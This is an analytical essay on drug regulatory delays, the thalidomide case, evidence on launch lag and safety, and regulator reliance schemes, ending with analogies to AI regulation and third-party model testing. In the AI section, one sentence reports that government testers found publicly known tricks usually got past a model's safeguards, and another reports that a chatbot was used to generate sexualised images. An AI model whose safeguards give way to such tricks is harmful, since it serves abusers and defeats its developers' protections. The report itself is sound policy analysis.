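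But the comparison measures benefits and harms differently. The benefit is estimated from the value of people's purchases, converted into years of life at what works out to $100,000 per year, rather than from a count of patients who lived longer. Olson objects that insurance inflates such a measure. When a patient pays $10 towards a $100 drug and the insurer pays the rest, the purchase shows that the drug was worth at least $10 to the patient, but not that it was worth $100. The harm estimate, meanwhile, covers only withdrawn drugs, so it omits injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. Both problems make faster review look better. The result makes it likely that faster review did more good than harm, but the ratio of good to harm is unreliable.

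### Visible and unseen victims

Critics of the FDA argue that it keeps delaying drugs, despite the many deaths this causes, because regulators are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for holding back a good one. Either mistake can kill, but people injured by a harmful drug usually know what happened to them, and they can talk to journalists and testify before Congress. People who die for want of an unapproved drug rarely know that it exists, and their families blame the disease rather than the regulator.

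Schmidt saw this from inside the agency. He could not find "a single instance" in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count. Staff therefore had good reason to ask for one more study. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concludes that people should not judge a regulator by harmful approvals alone. If faster approval led to hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs but earlier access saved thousands of people, the public would be better off, even though newspapers would report only the deaths.

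AIDS was an exception, but one that supports the theory. Patients with HIV were young, organised and well informed, and they knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988 they demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency had already approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in a record 107 days, and it later loosened its rules on experimental treatments.

The theory is weaker as a forecast. In 1990 Kazman described excessive caution as inherent in the FDA's political position and dismissed its reforms as failures. Two years later Congress introduced the review fees, and the United States soon overtook the EU as the first market for new drugs. Congress and the press could still punish the agency for a bad approval, so evidently either the incentive to delay was weaker than critics thought, or money and deadlines could outweigh it. The argument gives a reason to look for unseen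 victims but doesn't establish how many there are, and the nitrazepam figure shows what can happen when people repeat an estimate without checking it.

### Japan and the drugs that never arrive

The early debate was mostly about drugs that arrived late, but part of Japan's problem now is drugs that companies don't bring there at all. Mochizuki and Maeda (2026), in *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products*, report that 86 medicines approved in both the United States and the EU had not entered development for Japan as of March 2023. Of these, 72 originated at small new biotechnology companies or were for children or rare diseases.

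Slow regulators are only a small part of the explanation. Japan's share of the world drug market fell from about 25 per cent in 1998 to 4.4 per cent in 2023, and companies worry that the government will cut their prices after launch. A small company with one product may decide that a Japanese trial and application are not worth the expense.

Children's cancer drugs show how launch lags alone can mislead. Yamada, Sato and Hirakawa (2026), in *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology*, examined 77 FDA approvals between 2000 and 2025, each for one drug in one type of cancer. Among those that Japan also approved for children, the median wait fell from 48.9 months before 2017 to 21.1 months afterwards. Over the same period, the share that Japan approved fell from nine out of 11 to 21 out of 66. The median wait improved while more treatments failed to arrive because it includes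 only the treatments that Japan approved.

The fall in access is probably smaller than it looks from these figures. The earlier group contains only 11 approvals, and companies were still developing ten of the missing drugs for Japan when the study ended. Japan had also approved 22 of the 77 for adults, though not for children. The missing drugs were often those with the thinnest evidence. Japan had not matched 13 of the 14 American approvals up to 2023 that rested on the earliest phase of trials or on no separate study in children. Some of these drugs may turn out to do little for children, so Japanese patients may have lost less than the count implies.

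Non-release is the clearest case for the view that delay is mainly a loss. Patients in a later market may eventually get a drug with better warnings, but those who never get it avoid its harms only by going without it, and they cannot benefit from what doctors elsewhere learn about using it.

### The same argument about AI

AI companies and their investors make this argument most forcefully. Meta said that the Irish regulator's June 2024 request to postpone AI training "further delays bringing the benefits of AI to people in Europe". Two months later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify's Daniel Ek warned in The Economist that Europeans would miss out on the latest AI products. Meta had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to train on Europeans' posts.

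The American investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, took the argument about unseen victims to its extreme in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He did not estimate how many such deaths there would be. He was also writing about slower progress everywhere. A regional delay forgoes less benefit, because a region without the newest model can still import a medicine that researchers elsewhere discovered with it.

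John Lidiard more modestly asks policymakers to take delayed access into account. This only requires someone to try to measure the losses, without assuming they are large.

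## The view that later markets gain safety from earlier ones

A region that waits for a product sometimes avoids serious harm. Thalidomide, the sedative that led to the 1962 drug law, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. By the time it left the market four years later, it had injured about 5,000 children there and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. In the United States, where the FDA had not approved the drug, the agency traced 17 affected births. This is the strongest case for protective delay, but foreign experience only partly explains why the United States avoided most of the harm.

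### Thalidomide in the United States

In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide as a sleeping pill. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had started work there a month earlier, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to cause no problems. The 1938 law allowed 60 days for objections, and Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, repeatedly declared the application incomplete within that limit.

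Their first objections concerned the quality of Merrell's application, not harm in Europe. In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey described most of the thirty or so doctors' reports as testimonials rather than scientific studies. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed very little of the drug, so their survival at large doses was weak evidence of safety. Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, dismissed one section as "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had put little effort into the application because thalidomide was selling so well in Europe that approval looked certain.

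Around the start of February 1961, Kelsey saw evidence of harm abroad in a month-old issue of the British Medical Journal. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that a doctor named Leslie Florence had written to the journal about patients who developed abnormal sensations, first in the feet and then in the hands, after taking thalidomide for between eight months and two years. European doctors already knew about this nerve damage. It was the main reason Germany stopped selling the drug without a prescription, and Kelsey believed that European labels carried a warning by the time Merrell applied. The FDA had therefore been reviewing thalidomide for about five months without knowing of a danger that European companies probably warned of on the label. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but did not mention it until Kelsey asked.

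The nerve damage made Kelsey wonder what the drug might do to a fetus exposed to it for months. Nobody had yet linked thalidomide to birth defects. But doctors had recently learned that newborns could not break down some medicines, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It refused to run a longer study, though it offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 its representative argued that any problem would already have been discovered because so many people used the drug. European doctors had noticed more babies with missing or shortened limbs, but they did not know why.

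In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz connected the defects with thalidomide, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. Merrell told the FDA on 30 November that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug and formally withdrew its own application on 8 March 1962.

Kelsey's review kept thalidomide off the American market until births in Europe showed that the drug was harmful. Without the review, Merrell could have started selling it in November 1960, a year before the German withdrawal. The FDA might still have approved it eventually if the European births had not revealed the harm, with a statement that its safety in pregnancy was unknown. The agency had accepted such statements for other drugs, and officials had discussed one for thalidomide. Kelsey had not delayed the drug to see what happened in Germany, and she admitted that the news from there surprised her, since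 her own objections were "really on theoretical grounds".

The number of Americans the delay saved is uncertain. Ruth Blue of the Thalidomide Society, a British campaign group, told The Independent that the United States could have had well over 16,000 deaths and 11,000 survivors with injuries, based on the scale of the harm in Britain and Germany. This estimate is probably too high, unless Americans would have taken up the drug much faster than Germans did. Germans used it for four years, and Americans could have bought it for only about one year before the German withdrawal.

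The evidence also reached many American doctors late. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 of them, supposedly for trials, while the FDA knew of only 30 or 40. The company sent its first warning, in December 1961, to that smaller group and did not warn the others until the following year. In about half of the 17 affected births that the FDA traced, the mother had obtained the drug overseas.

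Confusion about where thalidomide was on sale even obscured its role in Germany. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, asked American medical centres whether they had seen more of these defects. Only one had, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati. The lack of an increase elsewhere should have strengthened the case against thalidomide, because it was not on sale in the United States. But Weicker had been led to believe that it was, and concluded that it could not be the cause. Staggered release can therefore help the first market too, because a region without a product can serve as a comparison group for one that has it, provided that researchers know who is using the product.

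### Comparing drugs with long and short lags

Estimating how much later markets usually gain requires evidence from more than one disaster, so researchers compare many drugs and check whether those with longer launch lags cause fewer problems after they arrive.

In *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, Olson examined drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. She counted the suspected adverse reactions reported in each drug's first two years on the American market and adjusted for other influences, such as the disease and patients' age and sex. Drugs that reached the American market longer after their foreign launch had fewer reports. Olson concluded that foreign use provided information that helped protect American patients.

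Olson also found a result that complicates this: drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reports than drugs launched first abroad, even though there was no foreign experience with them. A drug that reached Americans shortly after its foreign launch could therefore have more serious reports than one that Americans received first. Olson suggests that companies may launch first in the United States when they have a particularly good application. The difference was almost the same for novel and less novel drugs, at roughly 40 per cent fewer serious reports in each group, which counts against the other explanation she considered, that the drugs launched first in the United States were less novel and so had fewer risks.

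In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002. They estimated that a drug launched in the United States 12 months after its first launch abroad had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one launched first in the United States. They call this reduction "relatively modest", though it is a third of the average of 60.

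In Grabowski and Wang's model, the expected number of reports is proportional to (*L* + 1)^−0.13, where *L* is the lag in months. At 12 months this equals 0.72, a reduction of 28 per cent. Their figure of 20 reports comes from a simpler approximation. A few drugs with very many reports also raise the average. The median was 19 a year, so for a more typical drug the reduction is about five reports. A lag of five years gives a reduction of 41 per cent, so most of the gain comes in the first year. However, the formula they chose in advance has diminishing returns, so this pattern is partly an assumption.

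They also tried replacing the length of the lag with a yes-or-no variable for whether the drug had launched abroad first. That variable had no statistically significant effect. This is consistent with later markets learning from earlier ones, since a few weeks of foreign sales would reveal very little.

Japan is a good place to look for such learning because it often received new medicines late. *Analysis of pharmaceutical safety-related regulatory actions in Japan* (2010) describes the country as possibly "free-riding" on safety data from elsewhere. It counts the regulator's safety actions in the three years after approval for 135 drugs approved between 2000 and 2005. Drugs with longer lags had fewer actions, as did drugs that worked similarly to existing ones. Drugs approved through "bridging", in which a company extends foreign trial results to Japanese patients instead of repeating the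 main trials, had more actions.

The number of people in a drug's trials made no clear difference. The rule of three implies that moderately larger trials might not prevent many surprises. Companies may also run larger trials when they already suspect a problem, which would hide any benefit from the extra patients.

The link with launch lag also appeared among 338 new drugs that Japan approved between 2004 and 2014, 119 of which were subject to at least one safety action by the regulator. With each extra year of lag, a drug was about 10 per cent less likely to receive its first safety action at any given time (hazard ratio 0.87 to 0.92).

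In 38 of the 119 cases, Japan's regulator first acted without citing any Japanese patient who had suffered the reaction. It was responding to foreign cases or to problems with similar drugs. It was also more likely to act on drugs that had received more serious label changes in the United States. Safety information crossed borders, but these actions came after the Japanese launch. Japan could have used the same foreign reports if it had launched the drugs on the same day as other countries.

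### Whether waiting caused the difference

None of these studies assigned drugs to long or short waits at random, and companies have reasons for launching some drugs sooner than others. In Grabowski and Wang's data, the median American lag was three months for standard drugs and zero for drugs the FDA considered a significant advance. Those novel drugs also had more serious reports. Researchers adjust for novelty, but their categories are broad, so a late drug may look safer partly because it resembles drugs doctors already understand.

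Drugs that fail abroad create a bias in the other direction. A company will rarely seek approval for a drug that has just injured patients in another country, and Olson's data exclude drugs that the FDA never approved. Her sample would therefore omit a drug that a company abandoned for good before approval, as Merrell abandoned its thalidomide application in 1962. Such studies can miss the largest benefit of waiting, which is avoiding a very harmful drug completely.

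A more basic problem with counting safety actions is that the count depends on when a drug launches. Suppose foreign doctors discover that a drug damages the liver. If it is already on sale in Japan, the regulator adds a warning, and researchers count a safety action. If it has not yet launched there, the company can print the warning on the first Japanese label, and researchers count nothing. The drug looks safer in the second case even if it harms just as many patients.

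An early warning can prevent injuries if doctors act on it. Grabowski and Wang found fewer serious reports for drugs whose strongest warning concerned only pregnant women. They think doctors probably gave those women something else. But a warning helps less when there is no good alternative or no way to tell which patients are at risk.

The American studies count reports of reactions, which are closer to actual harm, but reporting is voluntary. The FDA particularly encourages doctors to report serious, unexpected reactions. Doctors may be less likely to report a reaction already on the label, so reports could fall after a long lag even if injuries do not. They may also report more about novel drugs out of curiosity.

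Safety actions also depend on the regulator's attitude. In 2008, the Japanese government set up a committee to examine scandals over drug-related hepatitis. Japan acted sooner on drugs approved after that year, though they were not necessarily more dangerous than earlier ones.

Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because American doctors' reports and Japanese regulatory actions have different weaknesses, yet both decline with longer lags. Foreign experience probably makes later launches somewhat safer, but neither measure shows how many injuries it prevents.

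### What a 10 per cent reduction is worth

The Japanese estimate sounds less impressive as a number of drugs than as a percentage. About 35 per cent of the 338 drugs received a safety action during the study. The table shows the result of applying the highest and lowest hazard ratios to that share, generously assuming that the lag caused the whole difference.

| Extra years of lag | Drugs with a safety action, at 0.92 per year | Drugs with a safety action, at 0.87 per year |
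|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 in 100 | 35 in 100 |
| 1 | 33 in 100 | 31 in 100 |
| 3 | 29 in 100 | 25 in 100 |
| 5 | 25 in 100 | 19 in 100 |

If Japan delayed 100 drugs by a year each, about three fewer would need a safety action later, but patients would go without all 100 drugs for a year. The safety actions Japan took for these drugs during the study added or strengthened serious warnings on labels. None was a "yellow letter", which Japan reserves for the most urgent safety information.

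Even if injuries themselves fell by 10 per cent, that would rarely justify a year's wait for a useful drug. Suppose a medicine would prevent 100 deaths a year in a region and cause five. Waiting a year would result in 95 more deaths. Cutting the deaths the drug causes by 10 per cent would then prevent one death every two years, so the region would need 190 years to make up the loss. In practice it never would, because doctors would learn about the danger within a few years anyway.

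The calculation gives a different result for a drug like thalidomide, which did far more harm than good. Much of the value of waiting must therefore come from avoiding rare disasters, which an average over approved drugs barely measures. Grabowski and Wang concluded that the United States should improve its monitoring of drugs after launch rather than return to long delays. The Japanese study of 135 drugs also recommends intensive data collection soon after launch, but warns that whoever gets the first drug of a new type "probably has to bear the risks".

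### Launch lag and review speed

A slow review and a late launch can protect patients in different ways, though people who discuss drug delays often treat them as the same thing. A longer review gives officials more time to find weaknesses in an application, as Kelsey did. When a drug launches later than it did elsewhere, harms have more time to appear in patients there, whatever the officials are doing.

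Most of the lag may arise before a review begins. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* tracks drugs approved in the United States or the EU between 2014 and 2018 across five regulators. Median review times ranged only from 9.2 to 14.1 months, but the median delay before companies applied ranged from zero in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia. Even if Australia's regulator had worked as fast as the quickest of the five, patients there would still have waited a long time.

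Researchers disagree about whether faster reviews make drugs less safe. Olson's *The risk we bear* (2008) studied the period when company fees sped up the FDA's reviews. Her sample contained 310 drugs and 96,751 reports of serious reactions, according to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. A ten-month shorter review was associated with 12 per cent more reports of serious reactions and 11 per cent more reports of deaths. Grabowski and Wang found no statistically significant link between review time and reports of serious reactions.

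They attributed the difference from Olson's earlier work mainly to two factors it had left out, a drug's launch lag and whether the drug carried the FDA's strongest warning from the start. But Olson included both in her 2008 analysis and still found an effect, so this explanation does not settle the disagreement.

The two results are also closer than they sound. Average review times fell from about 24 months to 14 between 1992 and 2002. For a fall of that size, Grabowski and Wang's main estimate implies about 4 per cent more serious reports, with a plausible range from 5 per cent fewer to 15 per cent more, which includes Olson's 12 per cent. One version of their model linked a review one year shorter to 1.2 more reports of deaths per drug per year, against an average of ten, though they suspected a few unusual drugs were responsible. Their study is better read as failing to detect an effect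 than as showing that there is none.

Deadlines may matter more than the length of a review. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines. Harvard News Office (2008) reported their concern that this could affect safety. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later commented, in *Time Enough for Safety*, on similar results that Carpenter and other colleagues published in 2012.

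Informal deadlines may have the same effect. Research published by the Cato Institute (2021) found that 18.64 per cent of drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved just before such deadlines had more serious adverse effects, including deaths. If rushed decisions are the problem, a launch lag may not protect the later market, because its regulator can rush too.

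Olson disagrees with Grabowski and Wang about review speed, but they agree that longer launch lags go with fewer reports of adverse reactions. A regulator that changes review speed may also change the launch lag. Olson (2009), in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches*, estimated that faster FDA reviews made companies 14 per cent more likely to launch a drug first in the United States. Americans got those drugs sooner, but without evidence from earlier use in other countries.

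### BEUC's case for holding back AI products

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, states the protective view about AI most directly. In April 2025, after Google and Meta complained that EU rules had made it hard to launch their AI tools, BEUC's Sébastien Pant denied that Europeans were missing out. He said that if companies could not guarantee that their products respected the law, those products were "simply not safe to be released on the EU market yet". Kroet (2025), in *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*, also quoted Diego Solier, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, who saw the delays as a sign that the EU's approach "needs recalibration".

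Pant's argument resembles Kelsey's first objections more than it resembles the drug lag studies. He wanted the company to meet Europe's requirements before launching there, and it could still launch in Europe and America on the same day. He did not suggest that Europeans should wait while Americans discovered what was wrong with a product.

His statement also treats "safe" as meaning "lawful". The two overlap, because using people's private information without a legal ground can harm them even if the chatbot works perfectly. But a product can break a competition rule without endangering its users, and a lawful product can still give dangerous advice. Euroconsumers, which represents consumers in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, was more cautious in the same article, asking authorities to give companies clear guidance so that consumers would not be "deprived from AI innovation".

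BEUC has also asked for stricter proof of safety, objecting in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) to the EU's postponement of its requirements for high-risk AI. Until December 2027, companies can use AI to assess job applicants, borrowers or insurance customers without having to show that it is safe. The requirements for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices start in August 2028. Europeans can use these systems in the meantime, so the postponement delays the safety checks but not the products.

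Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, shows that a legal check may reveal little about other dangers. The Irish data protection regulator took X to court over its use of personal data, and Kroet reports that Grok became available in the EU after X promised to stop the processing. Dealing with this privacy complaint did not prevent a later scandal in which people used Grok to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The EU responded with a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce such material.

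## The view that regulators should borrow evidence instead of waiting

The two views above disagree about what a region gains or loses while it waits, whereas supporters of reliance want to shorten the wait. By the time a company applies to a second or third regulator, the first has often spent most of a year checking the same trials. The later regulator could obtain that assessment, check whatever differs locally, and decide within weeks.

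Borrowing a first regulator's assessment would replace only part of what a long lag provides. The assessment covers the trial results and the reviewers' doubts, but little or nothing about general use, because the drug is usually not yet on sale when it is written. Another country could have learned from Frances Kelsey's notes how weak Merrell's thalidomide application was, but not that the drug caused birth defects.

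### Work-sharing, reliance and recognition

The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes three arrangements in its 2021 guidance for medicines regulators. In work-sharing, regulators divide a task, for instance when a company files the same application with several of them at once and each assesses a part. Under reliance, a regulator gives "significant weight" to another's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under recognition, a regulator accepts another's decision without assessing the drug again.

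Recognition usually needs a binding legal provision. If two countries want to recognise each other's decisions, they first have to establish that their systems are equivalent, which takes considerable time and money. The EU introduced a mutual recognition procedure for its member states in 1995. A country can also recognise foreign decisions without asking for anything in return.

How far each arrangement can shorten a delay follows from simple arithmetic. For any one drug:

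approval lag = filing lag + later regulator's review time − first regulator's review time

The filing lag is the time between the company's two applications. Under reliance, the company normally needs the first approval before it can file the second application, so the filing lag is at least as long as the first review. The approval lag is then at least as long as the later regulator's review. Work-sharing can bring the filing lag close to zero, so the approval lag is roughly the difference between the two review times. Recognition nearly eliminates the later review, but the later regulator still has to wait for the first to finish.

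### The British procedure, step by step

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened its International Recognition Procedure in January 2024. Despite the name, it is closer to reliance in WHO's terms, because the agency carries out a targeted assessment of its own and can reject the application. Under the rules in MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, as they stood in September 2025, an application proceeds as follows:

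1. The company gets the drug approved by a reference regulator. Britain accepts those of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States and the European Economic Area. The reference regulator must have done a full review itself, so a company cannot use an approval that was itself borrowed. Emergency approvals do not count.
2. The company fills in a form that determines the route. Route A is for straightforward drugs approved within the past two years. A drug goes to Route B if it meets any of more than twenty conditions. For example, it may be the first of its kind, its foreign approval may be conditional, or there may be newer safety data than the reference regulator saw.
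3. The company submits the same dossier, every version of the foreign assessment report and a list of any differences. It must also disclose whether another reference regulator has refused, suspended or withdrawn the drug.
4. The agency decides within 60 days on Route A or 110 days on Route B. On Route B it can pause the clock for up to 60 days while the company answers questions. If major objections remain at the end, the drug moves to the ordinary 210-day timetable.

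After approval, the company has the same duty to report side effects as any other company. It must also tell the MHRA without delay if the reference regulator decides, when reviewing the drug for renewal, that its risks outweigh its benefits.

The fastest route therefore excludes many of the drugs for which a second opinion is most valuable. In *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025) would nevertheless like Britain to relax several of the exclusions. Two of the three work for the drug company Eli Lilly, which would benefit from faster approvals.

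The MHRA now keeps to its time limits. In September 2026 the median decision took 60 days on Route A and 109 on Route B, according to MHRA performance data. How much time these routes save is less clear. From April to June the medians were 57 and 104 days, compared with 162 for new substances on the ordinary national route, as MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026) shows. But in September the national median for new substances was only 86 days, shorter than Route B's. These comparisons are inexact because one month may include very few new substances and the Route A and B figures also cover generics.

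Results for new substances were less impressive at first. Wang, Zhang and Uddin, in *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, examined decisions up to May 2025 and found that 14 new substances on Route B took an average of 184 days, longer than 110 days plus the full 60-day pause. Eleven of the 14 relied on an EU decision, so they reached the EU first. The other three relied on American or Canadian approvals and reached Britain before the EU.

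More companies might use American approvals if they could get the FDA's full reports. The MHRA wants the foreign assessment complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information. Skerritt and colleagues report that companies have trouble getting unredacted reports from the FDA and translated ones from Japan, so the European Medicines Agency has become the main source for reliance in general. In a survey of drug companies described in *Reliance into Action*, 22 (54 per cent) named getting unredacted reports as a hurdle.

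### Project Orbis and the Swiss figures

The FDA started Project Orbis in May 2019 so that several countries could review cancer drugs at the same time. Its partners include Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. The FDA shares its reviews with all of them, but each country makes its own decision. MHRA's *Project Orbis* describes three types of application, which differ in timing. In Type A, the company files with the partner within a month of filing with the FDA, and the reviewers meet while they work. In Type B, it files later, but the reviewers still meet. In Type C, it may file at any time afterwards, and there are no multi-country meetings. Type C is the most common, according to Skerritt and colleagues, and companies typically use it after the FDA has already approved the drug. Much of Project Orbis is therefore closer to relying on the FDA's review than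 to reviewing drugs jointly.

Britain, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland also share work through the Access Consortium, which is not limited to cancer. For drugs that went through Access between 2019 and 2023, companies filed with member regulators 68 to 93 days after filing with the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. Review times fell much less, by five days in Canada and 27 in Australia, though by 86 in Singapore and 102 in Switzerland. Nearly all of the improvement in Canada and Australia therefore came from earlier filing.

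Switzerland uses both reliance and work-sharing, so its figures allow a direct comparison of the two. The table gives the medians, in days, for new substances approved in 2025. They come from the *Executive Summary* (2026) that Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, produced with industry associations.

| Pathway in Switzerland | Swiss review | Filing lag behind the FDA | Approval lag behind the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
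| All new substances | 392 | 405 | 485 |
| Reliance | 307 | 460 | 601 |
| Access work-sharing | 395 | 79 | 128 |

Reliance made reviews considerably shorter than the 480 days drugs took on the standard Swiss route, but the reliance drugs were still approved more than a year and a half after the United States. The work-sharing drugs took 88 days longer to review than the reliance drugs, yet their lag behind the United States was about 470 days shorter. Only eight drugs in each group had American dates to compare. Reliance also didn't cause the whole lag, because a company that has already decided to file late in Switzerland is well placed to use a foreign approval.

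Late filing is the biggest practical weakness of reliance. Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a London research organisation. For new substances approved in 2025, companies filed in Switzerland a median of 569 days after their first application anywhere. The median gap was 670 days in Canada, 700 in Australia and 807 in Japan, but 69 in the EU.

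Companies never apply to sell some drugs in some countries. Of 241 drugs approved between 2014 and 2018, the FDA had approved 98 per cent by 2022, Australia 63 per cent and Japan 49 per cent, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Reliance may persuade a small company to apply if it makes applying cheap enough, but it doesn't raise low prices or enlarge a small market. Work-sharing does get companies to apply early, but they choose which drugs to put through it, probably those they were already keen to launch everywhere.

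Approval also does not guarantee that patients can get the drug. *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs* examined Project Orbis up to November 2023. The median time from British approval to a recommendation from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which drugs to pay for, rose from 137 days in 2021 to 302 days in 2023. NICE recommended only six of the 15 drugs it considered. The same analysis found no statistically significant difference in survival benefit between Orbis drugs and other cancer drugs the FDA approved, so the countries involved were not clearly speeding up approval of the most useful drugs.

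### Whether borrowing is safe

Regulators publish a great deal about how many days these pathways save but almost nothing about whether patients come to more harm. Skerritt and colleagues write that international collaboration has shortened reviews without compromising the evaluation of safety, but they don't compare injuries or later safety actions. They ask for research on whether drugs reviewed jointly carry more similar safety warnings in different countries. WHO encourages regulators to measure the effects of reliance and suggests tracking money saved, time to market and staff moved to riskier areas, but its suggestions don't include injuries.

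By Grabowski and Wang's formula, cutting a drug's American launch lag from 12 months to two would increase reports of serious reactions by about a fifth, if the lag itself causes the difference. Borrowing the first regulator's file would not prevent this increase, because the FDA had fully reviewed the drugs they compared. Sharing side-effect reports after launch might prevent some of it. The WHO recommends that regulators rely on one another's work for this monitoring too, and Japan's regulator has often acted on foreign cases before it had any of its own.

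Critics also worry that a regulator will copy another's mistake. Suppose each of two regulators misses a serious flaw in an application one time in five. If their errors are independent, both miss it one time in 25, but if the second accepts the first's decision, the flaw goes undetected one time in five. If American law had treated thalidomide's sale in West Germany as sufficient for approval in 1960, Americans could have bought it that year.

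It is optimistic, though, to assume that the two regulators' errors are independent, because both read the same trials. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, neither is likely to see it. A second review is most useful for finding weak evidence or bad analysis, like the mistranslations and testimonials in Merrell's application. The MHRA can still look for these when it has the whole dossier, but it has less time to do so in 60 days. New Zealand planned a different safeguard, recognising a drug only after two foreign regulators had approved it. Skerritt and colleagues object that this makes patients wait for the slower of the two.

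Ecuador has much weaker safeguards. *The therapeutic futility paradox* describes how Ecuador automatically registers drugs approved by leading foreign agencies, even when the foreign approval was accelerated and required further studies to confirm the benefit. The Ecuadorian registration doesn't include that requirement. Doctors in Ecuador could still learn from studies done elsewhere, but somebody there has to follow the results and act on them. This is one reason Britain sends conditionally approved drugs to Route B.

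Borrowed evidence may also fit the later market poorly, because people there may have different illnesses, take different medicines or store tablets in a hotter climate. WHO tells regulators to check for such differences and to ask the company for evidence if the differences could change the balance of benefits and risks. Japan took extra safety actions on drugs approved through bridging, which is weak evidence that local differences matter, since the actions may have had other causes.

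A regulator that borrows evidence for years may also lose the ability to judge a drug itself. In an Access review, a single agency typically assesses each scientific part of the application, and the others check its work. Skerritt and colleagues count greater agreement between regulators as a benefit of collaboration, but regulators would also agree more often if they had stopped assessing the evidence themselves. WHO argues that reliance should free staff for work that only a local agency can do, such as monitoring side effects in its own population. That is a good argument if governments let the agency keep its budget. If they cut it, the country loses the second review without gaining the extra local work.

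### What an AI regulator could borrow

Regulators usually have no approval file to borrow for AI, because most governments do not license general-purpose models. It is also unclear whether American developers may show foreign governments the models they submit to the US government before release.

Most of Europe's past delays were over privacy and competition law, so borrowed safety evidence would not have shortened them. It would be more useful to a government that was holding back a model because of its dangers or deciding which safeguards to require.

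The closest thing to work-sharing so far is joint government testing. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, tested the biology, hacking and software development abilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October. The American institute also found that publicly known tricks usually got past the built-in safeguards it tested. Only the institutes and Anthropic had the results until November, about a month after the launch, when the institutes published a report that any regulator could use. The institutes had access by voluntary agreement and could not block the release.

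The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has more members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, but its joint tests had a different purpose. American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone had been able to download for four months. They wanted to know whether institutes running the same test would get the same result, and found that small differences in method could change it. Regulators need to know this before they rely on each other's tests, but they can't use it to judge whether a new model is safe to admit.

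Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These are public, usually from launch day, and any regulator can cite them. Some come later. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first offered the model to the public in March 2025. The developer also chooses what a system card includes. A drug regulator would treat such a document as part of the company's application, which still needs checking, and not as another regulator's assessment.

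The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, produces something closer to a regulatory file. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, explaining the risks they found and why they consider them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, though a company that supplies an interim report can deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any required by national security law, while the public gets at most a summary. Under the AI Act, the Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it.

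A country with such an arrangement could use the EU's files much as Britain uses EU drug assessments. But it would mainly be borrowing the company's case for its model, unless the AI Office also shared its own evaluation. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, though it still has legal duties under the AI Act. A report written for launch also lacks evidence from general use, which would have to come from sources such as the serious incident reports the Act requires.

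Outside evaluators have recently gained much deeper access. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

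These evaluators can examine a company's systems before the public sees a product, and regulators in any country can act on the published findings if their own law gives them the power. To see unpublished findings, a foreign regulator would need the company's consent or a legal right to demand them. Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but METR can only report what it finds, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders. Regulators still have better reason to rely on METR's reports than on a system card, because METR is independent of the developer.

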